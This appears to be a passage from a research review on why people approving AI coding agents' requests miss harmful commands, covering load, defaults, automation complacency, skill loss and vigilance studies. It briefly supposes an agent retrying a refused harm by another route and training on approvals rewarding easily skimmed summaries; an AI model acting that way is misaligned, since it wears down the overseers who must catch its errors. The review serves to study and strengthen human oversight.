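which works out as *a* greater than about 1.25. An approver below that threshold allows everything she has not read, and one above it refuses everything. A slight increase in caution would leave most approvers on the side where they started, but it could only ever move them towards refusal. If load makes people more cautious, then, busy approvers should refuse as many requests as other approvers or more. The third prediction, that errors lean the way research on load and risk suggests, fails for approvals that are almost automatic.

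The example leaves out that, in practice, approvers can do better than both blind policies by reading the request, and that people who learn the odds from experience tend to give rare events too little weight, which would favour approval.

### Whether approving feels like the safe choice

The argument so far rests on refusal being the safe option, but an approver may not see it that way. If an agent is halfway through moving a database and the deadline is an hour away, refusing is also uncertain, because the agent may stop or may try something stranger. A nervous approver might prefer to allow the next step and keep the work on course. The gambling experiments cannot settle this, because one option was usually a sure payment and people did not have to decide which choice was safe.

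Approvers may fall back on whatever happens by default, and mental load strengthens that habit. In *Passive Choices and Cognitive Spillovers* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2019), people earned €0.40 for remembering a number for 30 seconds and €0.10 for working out, during that time, which of three sums was the largest. The computer had selected one of the three answers at random, and that answer counted unless the person changed it. People had to hold down a key to see the sums. They kept the preselected answer 32% of the time when the number was easy to remember, about as often as that answer was right, and 60% of the time when the number was hard. With a hard number, they never looked at the sums in 32% of rounds.

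An approval request also has a default, which favours refusal because an unanswered command does not run. On this evidence, overloaded approvers are likely to leave their agents waiting, which may partly explain why Anthropic's agents spend so much of their session time waiting for people. Load would favour approval only if the prompt made approval the default, for example by highlighting the "allow" button so that pressing Enter approves the command.

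In a second version of the experiment, with the sums left on the screen, people with a hard number kept the preselected answer 41% of the time. They were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose an answer when it was preselected than when it was not. An effect of that size would be worth designing against, but it is far too small to make a careful approver allow nearly everything.

Altmann and colleagues also tried removing the default, which forced people to choose, as an approval prompt does. People did better on the sums but worse at remembering the number, and they earned no more overall. Similarly, a developer who has to give each request proper attention may do her own work less well.

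### Risks taken by doing nothing

Some psychologists argue that people accept a risk more readily when it results from inaction. König-Kersting, Lohse and Merkel (2026), in *Attention costs drive differences between active and passive risk-taking*, tested this with a lottery that became either riskier or safer step by step. Some participants had to click to make each change, while for others the changes happened automatically until they clicked to stop them. In a laboratory session with 199 people and a step every five seconds, whether people had to act made no difference to the risk they took. In a second experiment, with 212 people and one step a day for ten days, participants took more risk when doing nothing made the lottery riskier, and less when doing nothing made it safer. Remembering to log in every day was a burden, and many people seem to have let the lottery change on its own.

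Pressing "allow" is an action, so this research gives no reason to expect distracted people to press it. But one click on the button that permanently allows a kind of command makes approval the default. A busy user could then keep accepting the risk for months without making another decision.

However, the evidence is weaker for drift towards risk than for drift towards safety. When König-Kersting and colleagues looked only at participants who moved the lottery by at least one step, or only at those who completed the final questionnaire, they still found that people ended up with safer lotteries when these came automatically. The corresponding difference for riskier lotteries was no longer significant.

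### The effort of refusing

Refusing usually takes more work than approving, because approving takes one keypress while refusing requires a reason and often a new instruction. Deciding carefully also takes mental effort, and Kool et al. (2010) discuss how that effort can make a simpler, less accurate way of deciding the better choice.

Load could make refusing more burdensome. In the example, the developer loses two minutes to a refusal now, in the middle of the email, while the 500 minutes of repair come later and may fall on a colleague. Suppose she is so busy that a minute now is worth three minutes next week. A blind refusal is then equivalent to losing 6 minutes next week, and she would have to overweight the harm twelvefold before refusing made sense. She would approve more actions under load without being any less averse to risk.

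If mental load increases approvals, the most plausible reason seems to be that refusing takes more effort than approving, though the experiments support this only indirectly. A busy person has little time now, however patient she is about the future, so this explanation doesn't require load to make people more impatient in general. The evidence that load has that effect is poor. Deck and Jahedi concluded that load makes people more impatient about money, but people became more patient in their first experiment, where the payments were hypothetical, and Ball and colleagues found no change. If effort is the cause, a prompt that makes refusing as quick as approving should lower the approval rate, most of all among the busiest approvers.

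### Tired judges

Load from a second task ends when the task does, but decision fatigue is thought to build up over a long series of decisions, so that people decide worse or fall back on the easy option. An approver who answers requests all day would seem likely to experience it.

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session, almost never by the end, and about 65% of the time again after a food break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that after many rulings in a row, judges tended to choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he was.

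Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected the same year, in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. Glöckner's simulations in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (2016) then showed that scheduling could produce much of it. Favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case shortly before a break will end their sessions with a run of refusals even if they are not tired. Danziger and colleagues' study is therefore shaky evidence for fatigue, and the effect it reported is probably too large.

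Even taken at face value, the parole study would not explain approvals, because the judges became more likely to refuse. Denying parole was quicker and also changed nothing, so we can't tell from the study whether tired people prefer the quicker option or the one that leaves things as they are. An approver has to choose between the two, since approving is quicker but refusing leaves the files unchanged. Fatigue would lead to more approvals only if tired people look for the quickest answer.

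Other research finds that people become less discerning after long spells of work, rather than more inclined to say yes or no. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects*, which is about decisions in cancer team meetings, reports that people become easier to distract and less able to evaluate choices. After long periods in flight simulators, for instance, pilots were more easily distracted by unimportant signals and worse at detecting critical ones.

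### Requests that nobody reads

Approvers can only be cautious about risks they are aware of. In Altmann and colleagues' experiment on defaults, people under mental load often never looked at the sums, and an approver who clicks without reading likewise doesn't see the risk. In that case, load could make her catch fewer harmful requests without making her refuse more harmless ones, whatever her attitude to risk.

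But an approver who leaves a request unread still faces the risk. If she realises she has not read it, the gamble is the same as in the example, and a very cautious person would refuse. People sign contracts they have not read when they trust whoever drafted them. Likewise, a distracted approver who allows an unread command must assume it is probably harmless, and being busy does not explain why she assumes this.

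## Automation complacency: how people monitor a system that usually works

An approver may learn from the agent's record to assume that it is working properly, and so become complacent. Aviation researchers were worried about complacency in pilots by the 1970s. A 1976 coding manual for NASA's collection of incident reports listed complacency as a category and linked it to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". But investigators applied the label after something had gone wrong, when it was hard to tell whether reliable automation had made the pilot less watchful.

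### The flight simulation experiments

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment designed to produce complacency in the laboratory. Twenty-four adults worked on three tasks in separate windows of one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main ones at a set level, and watched four gauges whose pointers wavered around the middle. Now and then a gauge malfunctioned and its pointer's centre shifted, and they had to press the key for that gauge. When they practised all three tasks by hand, they caught most of the malfunctions.

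Automation then took over the gauges. When it detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to respond before the fault cleared by itself. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, and the groups differed in how many of them the automation caught.

| Group | Caught by the automation, per block | Left for the person, per block |
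|---|---:|---:|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in turn | 2 and 7 in turn |

In the first block, the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups did about equally well. In every later block, the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the automation's failures, and after the fourth block it caught over 80%. The constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. For the last two of the 12 blocks, the experimenters switched off the automation, so participants had to detect all 16 malfunctions themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up.

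The two groups responded equally fast and did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so neglect of other tasks does not explain why the variable-reliability group caught more failures. Surprisingly, people whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block were no more watchful than people whose automation missed two, but each half of the group had so few people that a difference could easily have gone undetected. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduces a questionnaire on the subject, summarises later research in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people detected more failures when reliability was lower, but they still did worse than when they worked by hand.

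Parasuraman and colleagues had expected consistency to matter because the psychologist Ellen Langer had proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. By this reasoning, the view should harden less when the automation's behavior keeps changing than when a coding agent sends one harmless request after another.

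### When monitoring was the only task

The journal version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), adds a second experiment, bringing the total to 40 people. Participants in the second experiment only watched the automated gauges, without also tracking a target or managing fuel. They detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable.

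This result is the strongest support in this literature for an attention-based account, because it shows the recovery that the second prediction describes. In this experiment, people watched the same kind of gauges under the same kinds of automation but had nothing else to do, and the failures no longer went unnoticed. If constant reliability had convinced people that the gauges never needed watching, removing the joystick task should not have helped.

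Having a lot to do was not enough to cause the problem, however.

| What people were doing | Malfunctions they detected |
|---|---|
| All three tasks by hand | Most |
| Two by hand, gauges under variable automation | Over 80% after the fourth block |
| Two by hand, gauges under constant automation | Few |
| Only watching automated gauges | Nearly all |

People in the first row had the most to do and still caught most malfunctions. Those in the second and third rows had the same workload, but only one group did badly, so a shortage of attention cannot explain the difference. Another study in the 1992 report, in which automation took over one of the three tasks at a time, also suggests that workload alone matters little. People who still watched the gauges by hand responded faster when automation handled tracking or fuel. They also caught slightly more deviations, though that gain fell just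 short of significance. The benefit faded with practice.

Before the automated blocks, the experimenters told people to focus on tracking and fuel management while supervising the automation, so part of the shift in attention came from the instructions. The instructions cannot explain the difference between constant and variable reliability, because both groups heard the same ones, but they may explain some of the difference between monitoring alone and monitoring alongside other work. Those two conditions were also tested in separate experiments with different people. People who monitor alone do less well in experiments where only one failure occurs in a whole session, which is closer to how rarely an approver sees a harmful request.

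A gauge is also easier to judge than a command. Someone who looks at the right gauge within the ten seconds will usually see that the pointer has moved, so people who look more often catch more of these changes. With an uninformative prompt such as `python3 setup.py`, closing her email may fully restore a developer's attention without restoring her catch rate.

### From trust to a missed failure

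By 2010 there were enough experiments to support a general model. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same process, in which attention plays a central role. The model applies to the developer and her coding agent as follows.

1. **Task load.** The developer has her own work, and each request competes with it.
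2. **Reliability.** The agent's requests have been harmless for weeks, and consistently so.
3. **Trust.** She comes to expect harmless requests. How quickly depends partly on her, since people differ in their readiness to rely on automation.
4. **Allocation of attention.** Because she is busy and trusts the agent, she gives more attention to her own work and less to the requests. She stops opening the folder before she approves a deletion, or reads the command without taking it in.
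5. **Missed failure.** Usually there is nothing to miss. When a harmful request does arrive, she has not gathered the information that would reveal it.
6. **Feedback.** If nothing goes wrong, she learns that a glance is enough, and glances more briefly next time. If she notices a failure, she trusts the agent less and checks more.

The last step makes the process reinforce itself, and it also depends on whether she finds out about her mistakes. She will probably hear about it if she approves a command that deletes a colleague's files. But if she approves one that copies a password to a stranger's server, the program still builds and the approval looks like another success. Tan et al. describe a similar difficulty when automation degrades silently and operators have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while doing their task.

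A fairly simple learning process may be enough to produce this pattern. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a connectionist simulation, a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the connections between them. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability and the recovery that follows when people take a task back for a while, though this doesn't show that people work the same way.

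Alberdi et al. think researchers blame errors on complacency too readily. In their view, such errors may come from difficult decisions under uncertainty, and how people use a computer's advice depends on the case, their skills and the tool's design. A developer who approves an unfamiliar script may have thought hard about it and guessed wrong. In the records, her approval would look the same as one from someone who never read the request, so researchers need to know what approvers looked at.

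### Where people look

Eye-tracking studies have found that the more people trust an automated system, the less often and the less time they look at it, according to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. Attempts to infer trust from the pattern of eye movements have given inconsistent results.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tracked the eyes of experienced air traffic controllers who had an automated aid to warn them of aircraft on conflicting courses. When the aid failed to flag a conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar less than when they worked without the aid. This closely fits the fourth step of the model.

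Even people who look at the right display can fail to understand what it means. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007). The pilots often failed to notice when the autopilot changed mode. In some cases they looked at the display that named the mode but did not process it deeply enough to understand what the aircraft would do next.

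Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied the same problem by recording mouse clicks. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule, with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The readings needed to verify a diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify, so the experimenters could tell who had checked enough.

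In two earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues with this kind of task, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed, but a minority had opened every one. Manzey and colleagues suggest from their own experiments that people may accept bad advice because they don't check everything, because they see evidence against the advice and discount it, or because they look at the evidence without taking it in.

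Continuous partial attention could explain the first and third of these. A developer writing an email might not open the script, or might read it while composing her next sentence. It does little to explain the second, where she sees the line that deletes the folder and concludes that the agent must have a reason. Hiding her email would not change that conclusion. A log of what she opened would look the same if she had read the script carelessly, so researchers would have to ask her what she had seen.

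### Trusting one stream or scanning them all

The model and Stone's account both describe people who have several things to attend to and miss something important because their attention is elsewhere. In the model, people shift their attention from a system they trust to work that seems to need it more, whereas in Stone's account they keep scanning everything, even the sources they trust.

Complacency and continuous partial attention have nearly opposite motives. A complacent developer thinks the agent's requests contain no problems, while the person Stone describes is afraid of missing something. If Stone's description fitted approvers, a new agent and one with a long clean record should get equally shallow reviews, and the developer's own work should also suffer. The complacency model predicts that a new agent gets more careful reviews and that care declines as the record grows.

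The flight simulation favours the model on the first point, since constant reliability made people worse at catching failures while their workload stayed the same. It is less clear whether they used the attention they saved. If they had moved it from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the other group, but their tracking was not measurably better. Either the tracking and fuel scores were too coarse to show a gain, or people eased off.

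The two accounts can also work together. If an approver is following four chat windows, they compete for her attention, which is the first step of the model, and her trust in the agent then leads her to neglect its requests. Continuous partial attention would then help explain why she neglects something, but her trust would still be needed to explain why she neglects the agent's requests, the only ones that could result in her files being deleted.

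### When watching less is the right choice

Moray and Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that these experiments had not shown complacency. Someone with several displays cannot watch them all at once, so even someone who monitors perfectly will miss some failures. They argued that to call a person complacent, researchers must work out how often she should look and show that she looks less often. The right rate may be very low for a system that hardly ever fails.

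A simplified version of the gauge task makes their point. A malfunction lasts ten seconds, so someone who looks at the gauge every *T* seconds, where *T* is at least 10, catches a share of 10/*T*. Looking every 30 seconds catches one in three. Suppose each look costs *c* in worse tracking, each caught failure is worth *V*, and the automation misses *n* malfunctions in a 600-second block. The net benefit of monitoring is then

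(10/*T*) × *nV* − (600/*T*) × *c* = (10*nV* − 600*c*) / *T*

The person should look every ten seconds if the bracket is positive and never look if it is negative. For the highly reliable automation, *n* is 2, and she should monitor only if catching a failure is worth more than 30 looks. For the less reliable automation, *n* is 7 and the threshold is about 9 looks. If catching a failure were worth 20 looks, an ideal monitor would never check the highly reliable system and would miss all of its failures.

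*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a more detailed model of this kind to data from an earlier experiment. In that model, the best monitoring strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, which suggests they fell short of the ideal. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

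The 1992 results allow a partial reply. People whose automation varied in reliability caught far more failures, and they did no worse at tracking and fuel management. If looking at the gauges interfered so little with the other tasks, *c* was close to zero, and the constant-reliability group should have looked more. The experimenters had also told both groups to catch whatever the automation missed, so those who stopped watching fell short of the task they had accepted. However, the scores did not include effort, so if constant watching is tiring, *c* was higher than the scores indicate.

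Bahner and colleagues' method addresses Moray and Inagaki's objection more directly, because the readings needed to verify each diagnosis are known in advance. Anyone who opens fewer has measurably checked too little. Even so, a sensible operator might skip some checks if the diagnosis is almost always right and checking it takes a minute. Someone approving an AI agent's actions is in a similar position, and the best amount of checking for her may be too little for a colleague whose files are at risk.

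### What restores monitoring

Varying an automated system's reliability reduces complacency in the laboratory, but it is impractical in a product because users are unlikely to want an agent that is deliberately made worse in alternating ten-minute periods. Researchers have had some success with more practical remedies.

One way to reduce complacency is to give the task back to the person for a while. In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, people monitored an automated task while tracking a target and managing fuel. Partway through, some did the automated task by hand for ten minutes. One group did this at a fixed time, and in another group people did it only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. Both groups caught more failures once the automation was back on. A developer could try something similar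 by running the agent's commands herself for a short time each day.

Another remedy is to let people see the system fail. In Bahner and colleagues' studies, participants who had never seen a wrong diagnosis in training were more likely to accept one without checking. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affects people's later behaviour more strongly than a period of reliable performance does. This is encouraging because an approver sees far more harmless requests than harmful ones, and a single memorable failure might offset many of them. However, the experiments ran for only hours, so they don't show how long the effect would last over months of ordinary requests.

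Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that practice alone does not overcome complacency, that experts show it as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. These conclusions conflict less with the training studies than they seem to. Practising with a system that works gives people more reasons to trust it, and warning them that it may fail is less effective than showing them failures. Even experiencing failures did not eliminate insufficient checking, though it reduced it.

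None of these remedies gave people less to do. Variable reliability left the workload unchanged, and the ten minutes of manual control temporarily increased it. They restored detection because people came to expect failures, or had recently dealt with the gauges themselves, and so gave the automated task more of the attention they already had. Removing the other tasks also restored detection. Complacency in these experiments therefore required both competing work and a learned belief that the automation could be left alone.

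### Whether using agents wears down the skill to check them

In the complacency experiments, people could still recognise a malfunction if they looked for one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, fear that approvers are losing that ability, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" to agents. Bainbridge argued that the more work automation does, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are for the rare occasion when they must step in.

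Mitchell and colleagues also describe a second loop, which runs through the agent's training. If developers treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well, tired approvers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later versions of the agent would then produce more of these, even if nobody intended it, and approvers would have even less reason to look closely. This is a plausible risk where companies train on approvals, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility and do not measure it in any product.

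Some evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at Polish colonoscopy centres before and after the centres introduced AI that points out suspicious growths. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That would be a serious loss, but the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may account for some of it.

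Other evidence is less directly related to approving agents' actions. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity in people writing essays and found weaker connectivity between brain regions in those who used a language model. This could simply be because they were doing less of the work at the time, and it is little evidence of how well they could check an agent's commands later. Mitchell and colleagues also draw on blog posts and a Reddit thread about how hard it is to stay engaged. These show that some users find the work tedious, but they don't show that users have become worse at it.

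A study of developers by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), which Mitchell and colleagues also cite, is more directly relevant. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who keep all their skills also take such shortcuts when they trust a system, so the finding fits complacency at least as well as skill loss.

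The flight simulation offers a little evidence against rapid loss of skill. In the 1992 report, people who went back to doing a task by hand after ten minutes of automation performed no worse than before. Manzey and colleagues did find that people had difficulty returning to manual work, but only after using the most highly automated aid. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show how a year with a coding agent affects skill. Some approvers might even improve, because a developer who reads the agent's commands will see many that she would never have written herself.

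Skill loss and complacency require different tests. Researchers could take people who were once equally skilled, some of whom have since used agents for a year. Everyone would judge the same requests, with nothing else to do and a warning that some are harmful. If the long-term users have only become complacent, they should do about as well as the others. If they have lost skill, they should miss more harmful requests even under these conditions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers plant known errors in an agent's output and treat a missed one as direct evidence of degraded judgement. But an approver could miss an error because they can no longer spot it or because they never looked, and only the first problem calls for retraining.

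## How approving requests differs from a vigilance task

An approver who has kept her skills and doesn't especially trust the agent might still approve a harmful request because she has been reviewing requests for too long. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure for about 80 years with vigilance tasks, in which a person watches for rare signals over a long period. A developer who answers two hundred harmless requests and then misses a harmful one seems to fit that description. If so, the time she has spent reviewing could explain errors that look like the result of divided attention, and she would make them even if she were doing nothing else.

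### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar operators on British patrol aircraft missed more and more submarines the longer they watched their screens, even though they were well trained and wanted to succeed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and his first major results appeared in 1948. His apparatus, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, had a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white face one step each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 movements, the pointer skipped a step, and the person watching had to report this signal.

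The accuracy of Mackworth's participants fell by about 10% in the first half hour and kept falling slowly for the rest of a two-hour session, according to National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. A half-hour break restored it to its starting level. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, usually ended within 20 to 35 minutes in later experiments with many other tasks, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

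Some of Mackworth's participants also had to wait for instructions by telephone while they watched the clock. The phone rang only once, after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder. Waiting for the call lowered their performance overall, and they improved sharply once it came. These participants come closest to Stone's description, because they had to stay ready for a message that could arrive at any moment. Their results suggest that expecting an alert lowers performance even before the alert arrives.

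The vigilance decrement is too small to explain why approvers refuse so few harmful requests. Someone who caught 80% of them when fresh would still catch about 70% after a decrement of this size, but only 13.6% of the paid testers refused the planted command.

### Why people detect less over time

Psychologists still disagree about the cause, which Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) count among the field's central open questions in *Advances in vigilance research*. One theory, resource depletion, holds that watching uses up a limited mental capacity. Researchers quoted in the University of Cincinnati's *The Hard Work of Vigilance Can Improve on Cue* (2003) describe staring at a screen as a great deal of work and very stressful. A rival theory, mind-wandering, holds that the capacity stays the same but people let more of it drift to other thoughts. A third explanation is that people learn how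 rare the signals are and raise their response criterion. Finally, people may lapse, which means they briefly stop processing the display and their responses no longer depend on what it shows. Mind-wandering is one cause of lapses, so these explanations overlap.

Rest would help a depleted approver but not one who has correctly learned that harmful requests are rare, so the two would need different remedies.

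Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether sensitivity falls at all. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found only a higher criterion while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity. To reconcile these results, Parasuraman suggested in the late 1970s that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly, about every 2.5 seconds or less, and people have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A later meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that the loss was much more widespread.

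Thomson and colleagues then objected that many of these losses could be artefacts. People in vigilance experiments rarely report a signal that isn't there. If their criterion rises, they report fewer real signals, but their false reports can't fall much further, so the usual formulas show a loss of sensitivity even when there is none. To test this, the researchers had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. Some of the other words named animals without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. When the researchers compared only the responses to these two kinds of animal, the criterion still rose but sensitivity no longer fell. The same error can arise when measuring approvers, because they seldom refuse harmless requests.

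A better method is to vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report it at each strength. A higher criterion shifts the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its ceiling, because people who aren't looking miss even the most obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani used this method in their 2021 paper *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* and found all three changes. A commentary on their work, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance*, applied the method to data from another test and found no change in sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* didn't find one either, although its task was made fast and noisy to provoke a loss of sensitivity. It also traced an earlier report of such a loss to a badly specified model.

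In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used a task somewhat closer to approving requests, because it tested judgement instead of eyesight. Participants imagined they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers and had to decide whether the numbers together indicated malicious activity on a network.

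| Task | People analysed | Response criterion | Sensitivity | Lapses |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Visual signals (McCarley and Yamani's experiment) | 99 | Rose | Fell | More |
| Arrows slightly out of place | 553 | Rose | No change | More |
| Gaps between pairs of marks | 356 | Rose | No change | More |
| Numbers from a network | 180 | No change | Rose | More |

Lapses increased in all four, but in the network task they rose only from about 5% of trials to 7% over 12 minutes, and people detected nearly as many attacks at the end as at the beginning. If an approver normally catches 80% of harmful requests but lapses on 7% of all requests and allows those without looking, her catch rate falls to about 74%. For it to fall to 13.6%, she would have to lapse on 83% of requests, so not looking would be her normal way of working.

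A higher criterion could produce such a low figure more easily. On the barest screen, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 45% of harmful requests with a criterion of about 0.75. If the same people raised it to about 1.7 and could still tell harmful from harmless requests equally well, they would catch only 13.6% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuse fewer than 1% of the harmless ones. But an hour of watching probably wouldn't cause such a large shift. In an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun that Klein and Feltmate describe, the criterion depended much more on how common the signals were than on how long people had watched.

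To distinguish a high criterion for refusing from a lapse in attention, researchers could plant commands that range from slightly suspicious to obviously disastrous. An approver with a high criterion would still refuse a command that erases her home folder, while one whose attention had lapsed would allow it as readily as any other.

### One failure in half an hour

Most vigilance experiments present dozens of signals, while an approver may see one harmful request in months. The closest laboratory match is an experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Each participant had a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or a complex one along with other work. More people detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten, except in the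 group that had only the complex task, which did equally well in both periods.

A developer who supervises an agent while doing her own work most resembles the group that had several things to do. On this evidence, she is more likely to miss a harmful command late in a session than early on. This can happen even if she has never seen the agent misbehave and knows nothing about how often it does, except that nothing has gone wrong so far. The result for the complex task on its own suggests that the decline isn't inevitable, even over half an hour of dull watching, when the task is demanding enough to hold people's attention and nothing else competes for it.

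However, such an experiment records only one catch or miss per person, so it can't show whether late misses came from a higher criterion, a lapse or poorer judgement. The test with the paid testers has the same limitation, since each faced only one planted command.

Approving requests shares the main features of these experiments, since harm is rare, probably much rarer than Mackworth's skips, and most requests are dull. But requests arrive more slowly. Even the practitioner who had to click every ten seconds got only six requests a minute, compared with 40 judgements a minute in the network task. If Parasuraman's early analysis is right, slow events should raise the criterion and leave sensitivity unchanged. It is therefore reasonable to expect approvers to catch fewer harmful requests as a session goes on, though only measuring catch rates by session length can confirm this.

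### The approver cannot overlook the request

Mackworth's skips lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed them, whereas an approval prompt waits for an answer. Donald Broadbent, the psychologist who had found the rising criterion, concluded in 1971 that people's detection doesn't decline when signals persist. An approver should therefore notice a request as reliably in the third hour as in the first, and if her mind wanders, the agent will usually just wait until she responds.

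An approval prompt reliably signals that a request has arrived, but it doesn't necessarily keep the approver alert to danger. In a dissertation experiment, *Effects of Signal Salience and Cueing on Cerebral Blood Flow Velocity*, Hitchcock (2000) warned some people that a signal was about to appear during a 40-minute watch. Those whose warnings were always right kept detecting signals at the same rate. Performance declined for people whose warnings were right 80% or 40% of the time, and for people who got no warning. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, an approval prompt treated as a warning of harm is right only 0.1% of the time.

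Doing nothing also has different consequences in the two tasks. A clock watcher who does nothing misses the signal, but a harmful command runs only if the approver clicks to allow it. This makes approving more like the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which digits appear one after another and people press a key for every digit except, say, 3. The typical error is to press for the 3. Klein and Feltmate cite recent work by Bedi and colleagues that links these errors to a bias towards pressing, which fits with the digits being easy to tell apart. If the same bias affects approvers, a developer who gets many requests in quick succession should make more errors than one who gets them spread over a day. Requiring a different key for deletions might help, because the habitual keypress would no longer approve them.

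### Requests arrive in the middle of other work

Mackworth's participants mostly had nothing to do but watch. A developer has her own work between requests, which should protect her from some of the effects of monotony. In one early experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. By this reasoning, an approver's ability to spot bad requests should decline less over an afternoon if she writes emails between requests than if she just waits for the next one.

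But the request then reaches someone who is thinking about an email. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, studied security messages that interrupt people like this. BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* reports that people paid most attention to such messages after watching a video, while waiting for a page to load or after finishing with a website. Holding the message back until one of these moments made people behave substantially more securely.

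Unlike in a vigilance task, what a developer was doing ten seconds before an approval prompt should matter more than how long she has been at her desk. This is good evidence that divided attention contributes to complacency. It also suggests an easy remedy, which is to delay the prompt, since most agents could hold a request for a minute without much harm.

### Judging a request takes knowledge

Anyone with normal eyesight can see the pointer skip, but an approver has to understand the command and the task. Hossain and colleagues point out that the requested action may not contain the information she needs.

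Experiments on how complexity affects performance over time in vigilance tasks have had mixed results. When Jerison had people watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed signals throughout. Warm and colleagues had people apply a rule to pairs of digits. Detection fell over time with a simple rule and gradually rose with a more complicated one, but other researchers could not reproduce the rise. Gyles and colleagues suspect that some of these tasks measured eyesight or careless slips more than judgement, and they designed their own task to avoid that.

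Adams's results seem the most relevant to approvals because they distinguish between performance that starts out poor and performance that gets worse over time. An approver who can't tell what a script does will miss the harm in it even when she is well rested. Her catch rate should then depend mostly on what she knows and what the prompt shows, and only a little on how long she has been working, so a break would improve it very little.

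Approvers can also sort requests before reading them closely, which a clock watcher can't do because the steps look identical. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, boredom should mainly affect requests that look routine. Even late in the day, approvers would look twice at a command that openly deletes a folder, but not at a harmful script with a familiar name.

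### One answer changes the next request

The clock moved the same way whether or not anyone reported a skip, but an agent responds to the approver's answers. If she refuses one command, it may try to reach the same result by another route, so she may have to refuse the same harm several times. If the agent makes three attempts and she has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, she stops all three only 51% of the time. The chances may not be independent, because the first refusal might put her on guard or the third prompt might wear her down. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action, which would reduce the problem.

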